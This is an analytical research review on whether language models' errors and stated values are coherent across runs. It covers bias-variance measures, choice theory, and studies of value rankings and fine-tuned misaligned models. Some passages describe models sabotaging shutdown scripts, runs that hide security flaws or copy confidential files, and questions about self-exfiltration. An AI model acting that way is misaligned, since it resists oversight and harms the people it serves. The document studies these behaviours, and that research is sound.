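Graham and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by applying four other measures to the original data. They calculated the answer entropy and how often two runs disagree, a run departs from the most common answer, and a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true on the whole of GPQA and on its hardest fifth.

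This rules out the reading most people would take from the headline, that larger models in these experiments behaved more randomly. It doesn't make the original calculation wrong, because a larger model can vary less overall while variance makes up more of its remaining error. Hägele and colleagues said from the start that they were measuring the composition of error.

Hägele and colleagues report that other ways of splitting the error gave similar results, but this doesn't answer the objection. With squared error, two options and single-letter answers, the share of a question's error that comes from variance equals the model's accuracy on that question, so the shares in the 18-to-2 cases are 0.9 and 0.1. The formulas apply less directly to the commercial models, which gave a probability for every option in the main results, although the paper reports the same pattern with single-letter answers.

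### Errors that repeat

Models make many of the same mistakes in every run, so making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't necessarily mean more variance. A commenter on RobertM's post assumed that it does, and therefore called the results on hard tasks obvious. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that post-trained models had answered wrongly with high confidence, and sampled ten more answers to each at temperature 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the model gave the same invented name every time. This figure covers only confident errors, which are the most likely to repeat, so the share among all errors is probably lower.

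*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to predict the effects of policies, some of them counterintuitive. A majority vote over ten runs raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, and the paper concludes that the errors are systematic. The small gain supports this but isn't conclusive. Even if answers vary a lot between runs, voting can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

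*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of each problem with different documents. An error on one version made an error on the other 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for a Gemini model. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs, but random guessing on some problems could also produce ratios this high. For example, a model that guesses at random on a tenth of the problems, with a 50% chance of an error, and has a 2% chance of an error on the rest would have a ratio of about 8. A high ratio shows that errors are concentrated in certain problems, but it doesn't show whether the model gives the same wrong answer to them each time.

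These studies show that repeated errors remain common in newer models, but none tests whether such errors become more or less common as models improve.

### Comparing models with a stronger one

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used a different method to ask whether variance takes a growing share of error. At each position in a text, the study compared a model's next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q of a stronger model. For each candidate token x, let

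δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

The average of δ under the model's own probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average of its square splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = D(p ‖ q)² + Var(δ)

Chakrabarti calls the first part bias and the second part risk. On 58 biographies, with Qwen3-32B as the stronger model, both fell as the Qwen3 models grew. Bias fell faster, so risk's share of the total rose from 31% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 49% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

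The variance here is how much the disagreement between two models varies across candidate tokens at a single position. It is calculated without sampling outputs, so it doesn't depend on the temperature or measure how much runs differ. The result therefore isn't independent support for Hägele and colleagues.

The rise in risk share may also be partly due to how the share is calculated. When two distributions are close, the divergence is about half the variance of δ, so the square of the divergence shrinks much faster than the variance. If the stronger model splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens, a model that splits it 90–10 has a risk share of 76%, and one that splits it 60–40 has a share of 99%. The larger Qwen3 models are presumably closer to Qwen3-32B, so we should expect their share to be higher even if nothing else about their errors has changed.

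The paper's broader claim, that bigger models are less reliable, also relies on a relative measure, which compares the rate of unsupported claims at the start of a long answer with the rate at the end. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 63% to roughly 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 11% to roughly 28% for the largest. The relative increase is far greater for the largest model, but its rate of unsupported claims is lower throughout.

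### What survives

The finding about reasoning length holds up best. The problem Graham and colleagues identified doesn't easily explain it, because accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence. Mistakes in the answer key could lower the score on easy questions, but they can't explain the difference between long and short runs on the same question. So on the tasks tested, errors were less repeatable after long reasoning. The cause is still unknown, and the models tested are more than a year old.

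The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim about size. In some model families, variance makes up more of the error on the hardest questions as models grow, while total variance falls. A better test would use current models, repeat each prompt without changing the examples, and report bias and variance separately as well as their ratio.

The forecast of industrial accidents has the least support. Every experiment that measured bias used a task with a known target, such as a right answer or a set of unit tests. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. Even a commenter who defended the paper against RobertM thought it would be well calibrated to call it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

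## Does varying behaviour show that a model has incoherent goals?

Varying behaviour does not by itself show that a model has incoherent goals. An agent with one stable goal can act differently each time it faces the same choice, and a system whose runs pursue conflicting goals can produce the same frequencies of each action. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how choices relate to one another, especially within a single run. Agreement rates don't show this, and neither does error-incoherence, however the dispute about that measure ends.

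Here, goals are incoherent if no single agent could hold them together. Graham and colleagues apply a similar idea to answers, and call two answers incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. A model can recommend the motorway in one run and the coast road in the next without giving incompatible answers, if both roads are good. But its answers are incompatible if in one run it tells someone who has had four beers that driving home is fine, and in the next it says that driving home is dangerous.

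### Four reasons to vary

People also choose differently when offered the same options again, so psychologists and economists have studied this problem for about a century. An agent with a fixed goal can vary its choices for at least four reasons.

A model whose choices vary may be indifferent between the options. If two routes take equally long, a traveller loses nothing by tossing a coin. An experiment that forces a choice can make indifference look like an unstable preference. Graham and colleagues point to a study in which models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and picked each country with some probability. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

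A model's behaviour may vary because the request is ambiguous. In one experiment, reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down, and they often sabotaged the shutdown script. This resistance, which looks like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. That suggests the models had interpreted unclear instructions differently from run to run.

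Choosing at random can also be the best way to pursue a single goal. Suppose a guard, whose only goal is to lose as little as possible, can watch one of two warehouses each night, with goods worth 7 in the first and 3 in the second. A thief who knows the guard's habits robs one of them, and gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard watches the first with probability q, the thief can expect 7(1 − q) from the first warehouse and 3q from the second. The guard does best when these are equal, at q = 0.7. The expected loss is then 2.1 a night, compared with 3 if the guard always watches the first warehouse. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy.

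An agent with coherent goals may also vary its behaviour in order to explore. A buyer who usually orders from the better supplier may occasionally try the other one to find out whether it has improved. The optimal policy in training with a KL penalty is also random, because the objective penalises moving away from the original distribution.

The fourth reason is noise. The agent ranks the options the same way every time but makes errors when it compares them.

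### Thurstone's and Luce's models of noisy choice

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from an observer who compares the same two samples of handwriting repeatedly and doesn't always judge the same one to be better. In the model, each sample has a fixed value on a scale, but the observer's impression of it fluctuates. On each occasion, the observer picks the sample that makes the better impression. In the simplest version, the fluctuations are independent, normally distributed and equally large for all samples. The distance between two values is then

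S_A − S_B = √2 × z

where the unit is the standard deviation of one impression, and z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls as often as the observer prefers A. If the observer prefers A 70% of the time, z is 0.52 and the distance is 0.74.

The psychologist Duncan Luce started in the 1950s from a rule about choices instead. The odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate Luce's theorem that if every option has some chance of being picked, the rule holds exactly when each option i has a number uᵢ such that

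P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

This is the softmax formula at temperature 1, with utilities in place of token scores. For two options, the gap between their utilities is the logarithm of the odds, so a 70/30 choice corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains that Thurstone's model becomes equivalent to Luce's if the fluctuations follow a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Other distributions also reproduce Luce's predictions for pairs, so even exact choice frequencies for every pair would not reveal which distribution the fluctuations follow. Frequencies for choices among three options would, because only the double exponential reproduces Luce's predictions for those.

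Even if Luce's formula fits, the gap of 0.85 may not mean that the agent values A more than B. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the formula also describes an agent that first finds the best options and then breaks ties between them at random. In that case, A and B are equally good, and the 0.85 measures a bias in tie-breaking, which might come from past experience or mental associations.

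### The same split from two opposed agents

Now suppose that each run begins by drawing one of two agents. The first, drawn 70% of the time, always chooses A, and the second always chooses B. Over many runs, the system chooses A 70% of the time, although neither agent ever hesitates or makes an error.

Whether the variation comes from noise or from two agents with different goals can matter a great deal. Suppose a model reports a security flaw in seven runs out of ten and keeps it secret for later use in the other three. If the split comes from noise, the model leans towards reporting and sometimes slips. If it comes from two agents, the one acting in those three runs is committed to secrecy and may take further steps to protect it. The frequencies are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

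In *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) contrast two explanations for variation in human choices: either preferences vary and people act on them without error, or preferences are fixed and responses are noisy. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that a random utility can represent one person's changing assessments or differences between people. Thurstone had already recognised that differences between people could be a problem, and thought it safe to apply his method to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices".

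With a language model, it is harder to say whether the natural description is one person with changing moods or a population of different agents. Separate runs share the same weights, which fits the first description, but no memory carries over between them, which fits the second. An early token could also determine which agent is drawn from the population, as at the forking points that Bigelow and colleagues found.

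### Three consistent rankings that make a circle

With three options, a mixture of agents can produce a pattern of choices that no single ranking allows. Suppose each run draws one of three rankings with equal probability and follows it in every choice.

| Ranking in this run | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
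| Most common choice | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences are transitive within every run in the table, but across the runs the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. *Extracting preference relations from data* describes the general result as the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Someone who pooled the runs would conclude that the system has intransitive preferences, even though the preferences in each run are transitive.

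### Tests on triples

Two conditions on the choice frequencies help distinguish the accounts. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if the system chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. An agent with a fixed ranking passes if it makes the wrong choice in each pair less than half the time. The three-ranking system fails because it chooses A over C only a third of the time.

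The second condition is the triangle inequality, which *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives as

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any single ranking makes one or two of these three preferences true, so under a mixture of rankings their probabilities must sum to between 1 and 2. The three-ranking system passes because its probabilities sum to exactly 2. An agent whose preferences really are circular, but who departs from them 10% of the time, fails with a sum of 2.7.

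If a system fails the first test and passes the second, its choices can't come from a fixed ranking with small errors, but they could come from a mixture of rankings. We learn much less if it passes both. A system that flips a coin for every choice passes both, and any set of choices that fits Luce's formula also fits some mixture of rankings, because each set of fluctuating impressions puts the options in some order.

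*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) applied the second test to 13 people with damage to a brain region important for judging value. Earlier studies had found that such patients choose in circles more often than other people. These patients did too, in 9.9% of cases compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But when they made each choice in a set 15 times, none of 39 tests showed a significant violation of the triangle inequality. Healthy people violated it in 5 of 60 tests. The patients' choices varied more, and this variation alone can produce circles. The result still doesn't show that each patient had one steady goal, because the mixture model lets the ranking change from one choice to the next.

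These tests also need a lot of data. Brown and colleagues reanalysed 200 choices from each of 30 people, 18 of whom an earlier study had classified as intransitive. A model that allows intransitive preferences best fitted only seven people. Shifting rankings best fitted six, a fixed ranking with errors best fitted eight, and the results for the other nine were inconclusive.

### Choices within one run

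Choice frequencies from separate runs don't show which preferences occur together. For example, one system might draw its ranking of four options from ABCD and BADC with equal probability, and another from ABDC and BACD. Both would choose A over B half the time, C over D half the time, and A or B over C or D every time. Their choice frequencies would also match for any larger set of options. But the first system prefers C to D whenever it prefers A to B, while the second prefers D to C. Detecting this difference requires having a system make both choices in the same run. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reports a recent proof that linked sequences of choices between two options identify the mix of preferences.

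The same approach works for the 70/30 split and for circular preferences. When a run faces the 70/30 choice twice, its two choices match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if the split comes from independent errors, and always match if it comes from two opposed agents. An agent with circular preferences that departs from them a third of the time produces the same pair frequencies as the three-ranking system. But if its errors are independent, a third of its runs contain a full circle in one direction or the other, which the three-ranking system never produces.

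This test is harder to apply to language models because a run's earlier choices are part of its context, so a model may repeat an answer merely because it has just given it. A better test uses choices that don't resemble each other but follow from the same goal, such as whether to report a flaw and, later, whether to leave the evidence in a log file.

Seeing its earlier choices doesn't always make a model more consistent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models a record of their last ten choices between gambles. The average number of tests a model passed, out of 30, fell from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak stochastic transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the triangle inequality. But each choice followed a different record, so the results may reflect the changing context more than a conflict between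 goals within one run.

### Higher stakes and a neutral option

Two further changes to the experiment help to distinguish the possible causes of a 70/30 split. The first is to triple the stakes. If the split comes from noise, and the noise stays the same, a utility gap of 0.85 grows to 2.54 and the agent chooses A 93% of the time. If it comes from two agents with opposed preferences, both care more than before, but the split stays at 70/30. The second change is to add an option that expresses no preference.

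| Cause of the 70/30 split | Two choices in one run match | Split after tripling the stakes | Chooses a neutral option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with a biased tie-break | 58% | 70/30 | Usually |
| Mixed strategy | 58% | 70/30 | No |
| Noise around a fixed ranking | 58% | 93/7 | Sometimes |
| Two agents with strong, opposed preferences | 100% | 70/30 | No |

The predictions for the first three causes assume that the draws within a run are independent. A mixed strategy also needs an opponent or something to learn, so a researcher can often rule it out from the task alone. To test for ambiguity, the researcher can instead reword the request until it has only one reasonable reading and see whether the variation disappears.

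Neither change gives a clean test of a language model. The stakes are usually just a sentence in the prompt, and a model may not respond to them as it would to real ones. A model may also give a neutral answer out of habit. Most of the models tested for stochastic collapse preferred "Maybe" to both "Yes" and "No", so a model that declines to choose may still have a preference that would affect its actions. Graham and colleagues combine several of these precautions. They ask short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and they let the model say it has no preference.

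### The case that conflicting runs are incoherent

If a model pursues conflicting goals in different runs, no single goal explains its behaviour over time or across copies. For example, it may tighten a server's security in one run and loosen it in the next, so knowing its goal in the first run doesn't help predict what it will do in the second.

A system that pursues one goal in some runs and a second goal in the rest behaves differently from an agent pursuing a compromise between the two. Suppose that 70% of runs produce an agent that values option A at 1 and B at 0, the other 30% produce an agent that values them the other way round, and both types value a third option, C, at 0.8. If each agent picks its favourite, the average result is worth 0.7 by the first type's values and 0.3 by the second's. If every agent chose C, the result would be worth 0.8 by both. Whatever weights an agent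 gave the two goals, it would do better by always choosing C than by choosing as this system does. One can always invent a goal afterwards that fits, such as "choose A in 70% of runs", but that only describes what the system did.

The conflict can also cost the system money. Suppose the three-ranking system holds B, and a trader offers each new run a swap for a small fee. The trader first offers to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. Two thirds of runs accept each offer. After 4.5 offers on average, the system holds B again and has paid three fees, although every run that paid got something it preferred.

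### The case that a single run is enough

A model whose behaviour varies between runs can still pursue a goal consistently within a single run. If one run in ten sets out to copy confidential files, it doesn't help their owner that the other nine would have protected them. One run is also enough to do something that can't be undone. Variation between runs limits the damage mainly when a goal needs many runs to work together. For example, if 70% of runs push a project one way and 30% push it back equally hard, the project advances at 40% of the speed it would if all the runs agreed.

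Rare behaviour matters for the same reason. If a model does something in 1 run out of 10,000, it will do it about 100 times in a million runs, give or take 10. Yet the entropy of this behaviour is 0.001 nats, so the model looks almost perfectly consistent by most measures of variation.

Tests of ordinary size would also miss it. The behaviour has a 0.2% chance of appearing in 20 runs, and it takes about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Graham and colleagues, who sampled 20 answers to each question, acknowledge that they can't rule out especially rare variation. If a behaviour never appears in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

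The disagreement is partly about whether the agent is the model across all its runs or a single run. A model that pursues conflicting goals in different runs is incoherent as one agent, but each run may still be a coherent agent. Sohl-Dickstein's argument that varying goals are safer concerns the model across all its runs, while a person who gives a model access to a bank account has to deal with a single run.

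### What a lower temperature hides

If a single token decides between A and B, a model that chooses A 70% of the time at temperature 1 will choose it 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always at temperature zero. The model's scores for A and B are the same at each temperature, so the tendency towards B is still there. If a change in the prompt lowered A's score by one point relative to B's, A's share would fall from 70% to 46% at temperature 1, and at temperature zero the model would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B.

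Lowering the temperature can turn a mixture of consistent rankings into circular preferences. Suppose a model uses a single token to choose between any two of A, B and C, with the same probabilities as the three-ranking system. At temperature 0.5, each two-thirds preference becomes four fifths, and the sum in the triangle inequality rises from 2 to 2.4, above the limit of 2. At temperature zero, the model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is inconsistent with any ranking.

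Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober's results from 20 open-weight models fit this arithmetic. The average number of triangle-inequality tests that a model passed rose from 25.2 out of 30 at temperature 0.2 to 28.1 at temperature 2. They attribute the increase to probabilities moving towards 50/50, which always passes, and not to more coherent preferences. Results for weak stochastic transitivity didn't change systematically, as expected, because temperature doesn't alter which of two tokens is more likely.

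The effect is different if an earlier part of the output, such as a sentence about which risk matters most, settles the ranking. With greedy decoding and no rounding differences, the model writes the same sentence every time, so all runs follow one ranking and the system looks like a single consistent agent. The other rankings can return if someone raises the temperature or rewords the prompt.

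## Do the values that models express become steadier?

When models choose between two outcomes, the choices of more capable models fit a single ranking better, at least among models released up to early 2025. This doesn't show that their values vary less from run to run, because most experiments on values also change the order or wording of the options, and some use greedy decoding. The one experiment that changes nothing between runs found that chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. It reports no trend with size or release date, and found that narrow training can make the same model contradict itself often.

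An early survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), suggested that steadiness depends on the question. It put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models. In the 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the commonsense action. In the 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, though some had clear preferences.

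### Fitting one ranking to thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of possible states of the world. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", answering only A or B. For each pair tested, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often each outcome was chosen. They fitted each model's ranking to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, choosing many of them because the two outcomes seemed close in the ranking.

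They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of fluctuation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a σ of 0.5, the fraction is 1.41 and x should win 92% of the time.

The main score is the share of pairs left out of the fit in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This score rose with capability and had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that picks letters at random. Circular preferences also became rarer. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected from coin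 flips.

Larger models were more decisive too. GPT-4o's average confidence, meaning the share of answers that went to the outcome it favoured in each pair, was 90.3%. (Coin flips score 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 flips rarely split exactly evenly.)

None of these scores measures variation between runs alone. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000. When the choice was between $3,000 and the car, it answered A whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 split. That makes sense for fitting utilities, but a model that always answers A doesn't vary between runs of the same prompt. If GPT-4o always answered A on a fifth of the pairs and always chose the same option on the rest, its confidence would be 90% even with no randomness from sampling.

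The fit also depends on how decisive a model is. A model with a perfectly consistent ranking might still choose the higher-ranked outcome only 60% of the time. With 20 answers per pair, it would then choose the lower-ranked outcome more often in about 19% of pairs (counting half of the ties), so even its true utilities would score only 81%. A model with the same ranking that chose the higher-ranked outcome 90% of the time would score almost 100%. Some of the improvement with capability probably comes from larger models being more decisive and favoring one answer letter less.

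The fitted averages were also stable across temperatures, with correlations above 0.99 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed the questions after long software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found, based on more than 1.2 million choices, that the preferences of five models shifted substantially with the task they were doing, such as writing a news article or a video script. An unrelated log may affect a model's preferences less than a task that calls for a particular voice.

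### What happens when a model can decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had to rate its preference on a four-point scale with no neutral point. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in all 330 trials, which covered every pair of countries in both directions, three times each, at temperature 1.

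Both results could be accurate. GPT-4o may be indifferent and only favor one option when it has to choose, or post-training may have taught it to give a neutral answer that hides a real preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their ranking of countries isn't directly comparable with the original. Either way, GPT-4o's answers to this question were perfectly steady once it could decline to choose.

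In their other experiments, Khan and colleagues changed the format of the questions with the temperature set to zero, so the shifts in models' answers came from the prompt and not from sampling. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the text of an option, often moved answers to opinion surveys by more than the typical difference between countries.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

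If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions of each outcome, making seven with the original. Each model then compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model preferred each of the seven versions to one of the other outcomes. A curve passed if this rate never fell as the versions improved.

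On average, 59.5% of curves passed. The models could tell the versions apart, since they chose the better one 97% of the time when choosing between two versions of the same outcome. The table shows pass rates, in percent, for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
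| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The middle model of the GPT-5.4 family did best, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability and that reasoning matters more than size. Reasoning helped five of the six models but lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate by almost nine points.

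The models still seem to have a rough ranking, with many small errors in it. A curve passes only if all six steps go in the right direction, so a pass rate of 59.5% corresponds to about one step in twelve going wrong, if the steps are independent. A version's place on the ladder also predicted held-out choices well.

A model can also score well on the test by ignoring the edits. A model that always answers A wins half the contests at every step, which gives a flat curve, and a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves and also wrote the ladders, so its high score is hard to interpret.

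Pass rates also depended on the subject. With reasoning off, they averaged 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for the preservation of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. Scherrer and colleagues similarly found that models were less certain about ambiguous moral questions.

All trials used temperature zero, so the 20 answers in each contest could differ only because of the order of the options and small effects such as rounding. The experiment measures how consistent a model's answers to different questions are with each other, but not how much its answer to one question varies.

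### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

A preference can be stable without motivating anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a named country. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

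The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better, because pieces written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against pieces written without one. The appeal clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promised outcomes did sometimes matter. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the piece won only 40.5% of comparisons against one with no sponsor.

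A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about these experiments, objects that post-training rewards quality regardless of the stakes, so it may have broken a link between preference and effort that still exists in base models. The experiment can't test this because all seven models had been through post-training. A model may also not believe the sponsor is real.

Despite this result, models' preferences do predict some of their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may predict what a model chooses or recommends, but not how much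 effort it puts into a task.

### Twenty answers to the same question

These experiments all changed something besides the random draw, such as the order of the options or the promised reward. Graham and colleagues kept the prompt identical in their main experiment. They sampled each model 20 times on 175 open-ended questions, mostly at default settings, and looked for incompatible answers.

The questions were chosen to leave little room for ambiguity or indifference. One asks whether it is acceptable to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Others ask about the model's tools and its unintended goals. Some come from users with delusions, such as a nursing student who claims a gift for healing by touch. A model that always declined to answer a question was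 counted as holding a single position on it.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the 20 answers side by side and sorted them into groups of compatible answers. The score was the entropy over the groups. A 19–1 split scores 0.20 nats, and a 10–10 split scores 0.69.

The 16 chat models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 0.06 nats, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. A model would get that score if one of its 20 answers disagreed with the others on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the rest. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model, so even the steadiest model contradicted itself on about ten of the 175.

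The result depends on the judge, which was also one of the 16 models. Graham and colleagues had it sort every set of answers three times, in shuffled order. Its verdicts on whether a set contained one position or several matched between passes 92% of the time. It made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with known groupings, and a smaller Claude model's verdicts matched its own on 92% of the real sets. A check using an algorithm that clusters texts by similarity, without a language model, is less convincing. The algorithm split 95% of the sets the judge split, but it found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would have split most sets anyway.

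Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that the chat models are coherent. They acknowledge that their idea of a clear question often matches what post-training teaches, which could favour these models. They also turned reasoning off in most models that offer it and set it to low in the other three, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

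### Separating sampling from framing

In a second test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 short, mostly factual questions in three ways. For example, the question of whether goldfish have three-second memories came on its own, with praise for the model and with blame. They sampled 20 answers to each version and split the total entropy into two parts:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

G is the position an answer takes, and V is the version of the question. H(G | V) is the average entropy within one version, which comes from sampling. I(G; V) is the entropy added by pooling the answers to all three versions, which comes from framing. If a model always answers yes to one version and no to the other two, the total entropy is 0.64 nats, all from framing. If it answers yes in a third of the runs of every version, the total is the same but all of it comes from sampling.

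Every chat model held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Where answers varied noticeably, sampling contributed several times as much to the variation as framing did. The same formula could separate order effects from sampling in forced-choice experiments. For example, a model that always answers A would have 0.69 nats of entropy over the two outcomes, all of it from the order of the options.

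### The evidence on capability

Mazeika and colleagues found their trend in models ranging from half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and it may have largely levelled off since. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of held-out choices for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 95.6% for the best model, Qwen3.6 Plus. But the choices in this experiment were probably easier to predict, because most involved numbers of lives saved, and saving more is usually better.

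Graham and colleagues tested models from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano up to Claude Fable 5 and report no trend in steadiness with size or release date. A small trend would be hard to detect, because the average score is already close to zero and the judge's verdicts vary a little between passes. When they re-measured Hägele and colleagues' data, they did find larger models steadier, but those data came from exam questions, where a model's answers agree partly because they are correct.

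Capability may therefore make expressed values steadier among small or older models, but there is little evidence that it still does so among recent ones. None of these studies repeatedly samples answers to the same value questions from models that differ only in size.

### Narrow training can undo the steadiness

Graham and colleagues' clearest evidence on the effect of training comes from fine-tuned versions of a single model, GPT-4.1. They trained each version on a narrow set of examples, following methods that researchers use to create misaligned models for study. One version learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Another, called Wolf, learned individually harmless facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Two more learned to answer economics questions, one with a left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant.

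The fine-tuned models' answers to the 175 questions had 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher entropy. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to 2.4 equally common positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities. Wolf was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was, although earlier researchers had described it as taking on Hitler's persona.

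Some of the increase in incoherence may come from lost ability. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the two most incoherent models, the insecure-code model and one trained to exploit the way its tasks were scored, solved 78% and 74%. But Wolf solved 95% and the two economics models 94% and 95%, and all three also contradicted themselves more than the chat models did. A model can therefore become much less steady without changing size or losing measured ability.

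Most post-training makes output less random, but here further training made it more random, possibly because the examples were narrow. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, the economics models became as steady as GPT-4.1 again, though the number of trials was small. Adding reasoning to the training examples of three other models lowered their scores by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but they were still less steady than the chat models.

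This matters for research that uses such models as stand-ins for an AI with a stable harmful goal. Researchers usually report how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Like an agent's average success rate, this figure doesn't show whether the model gives misaligned answers to the same questions every time.
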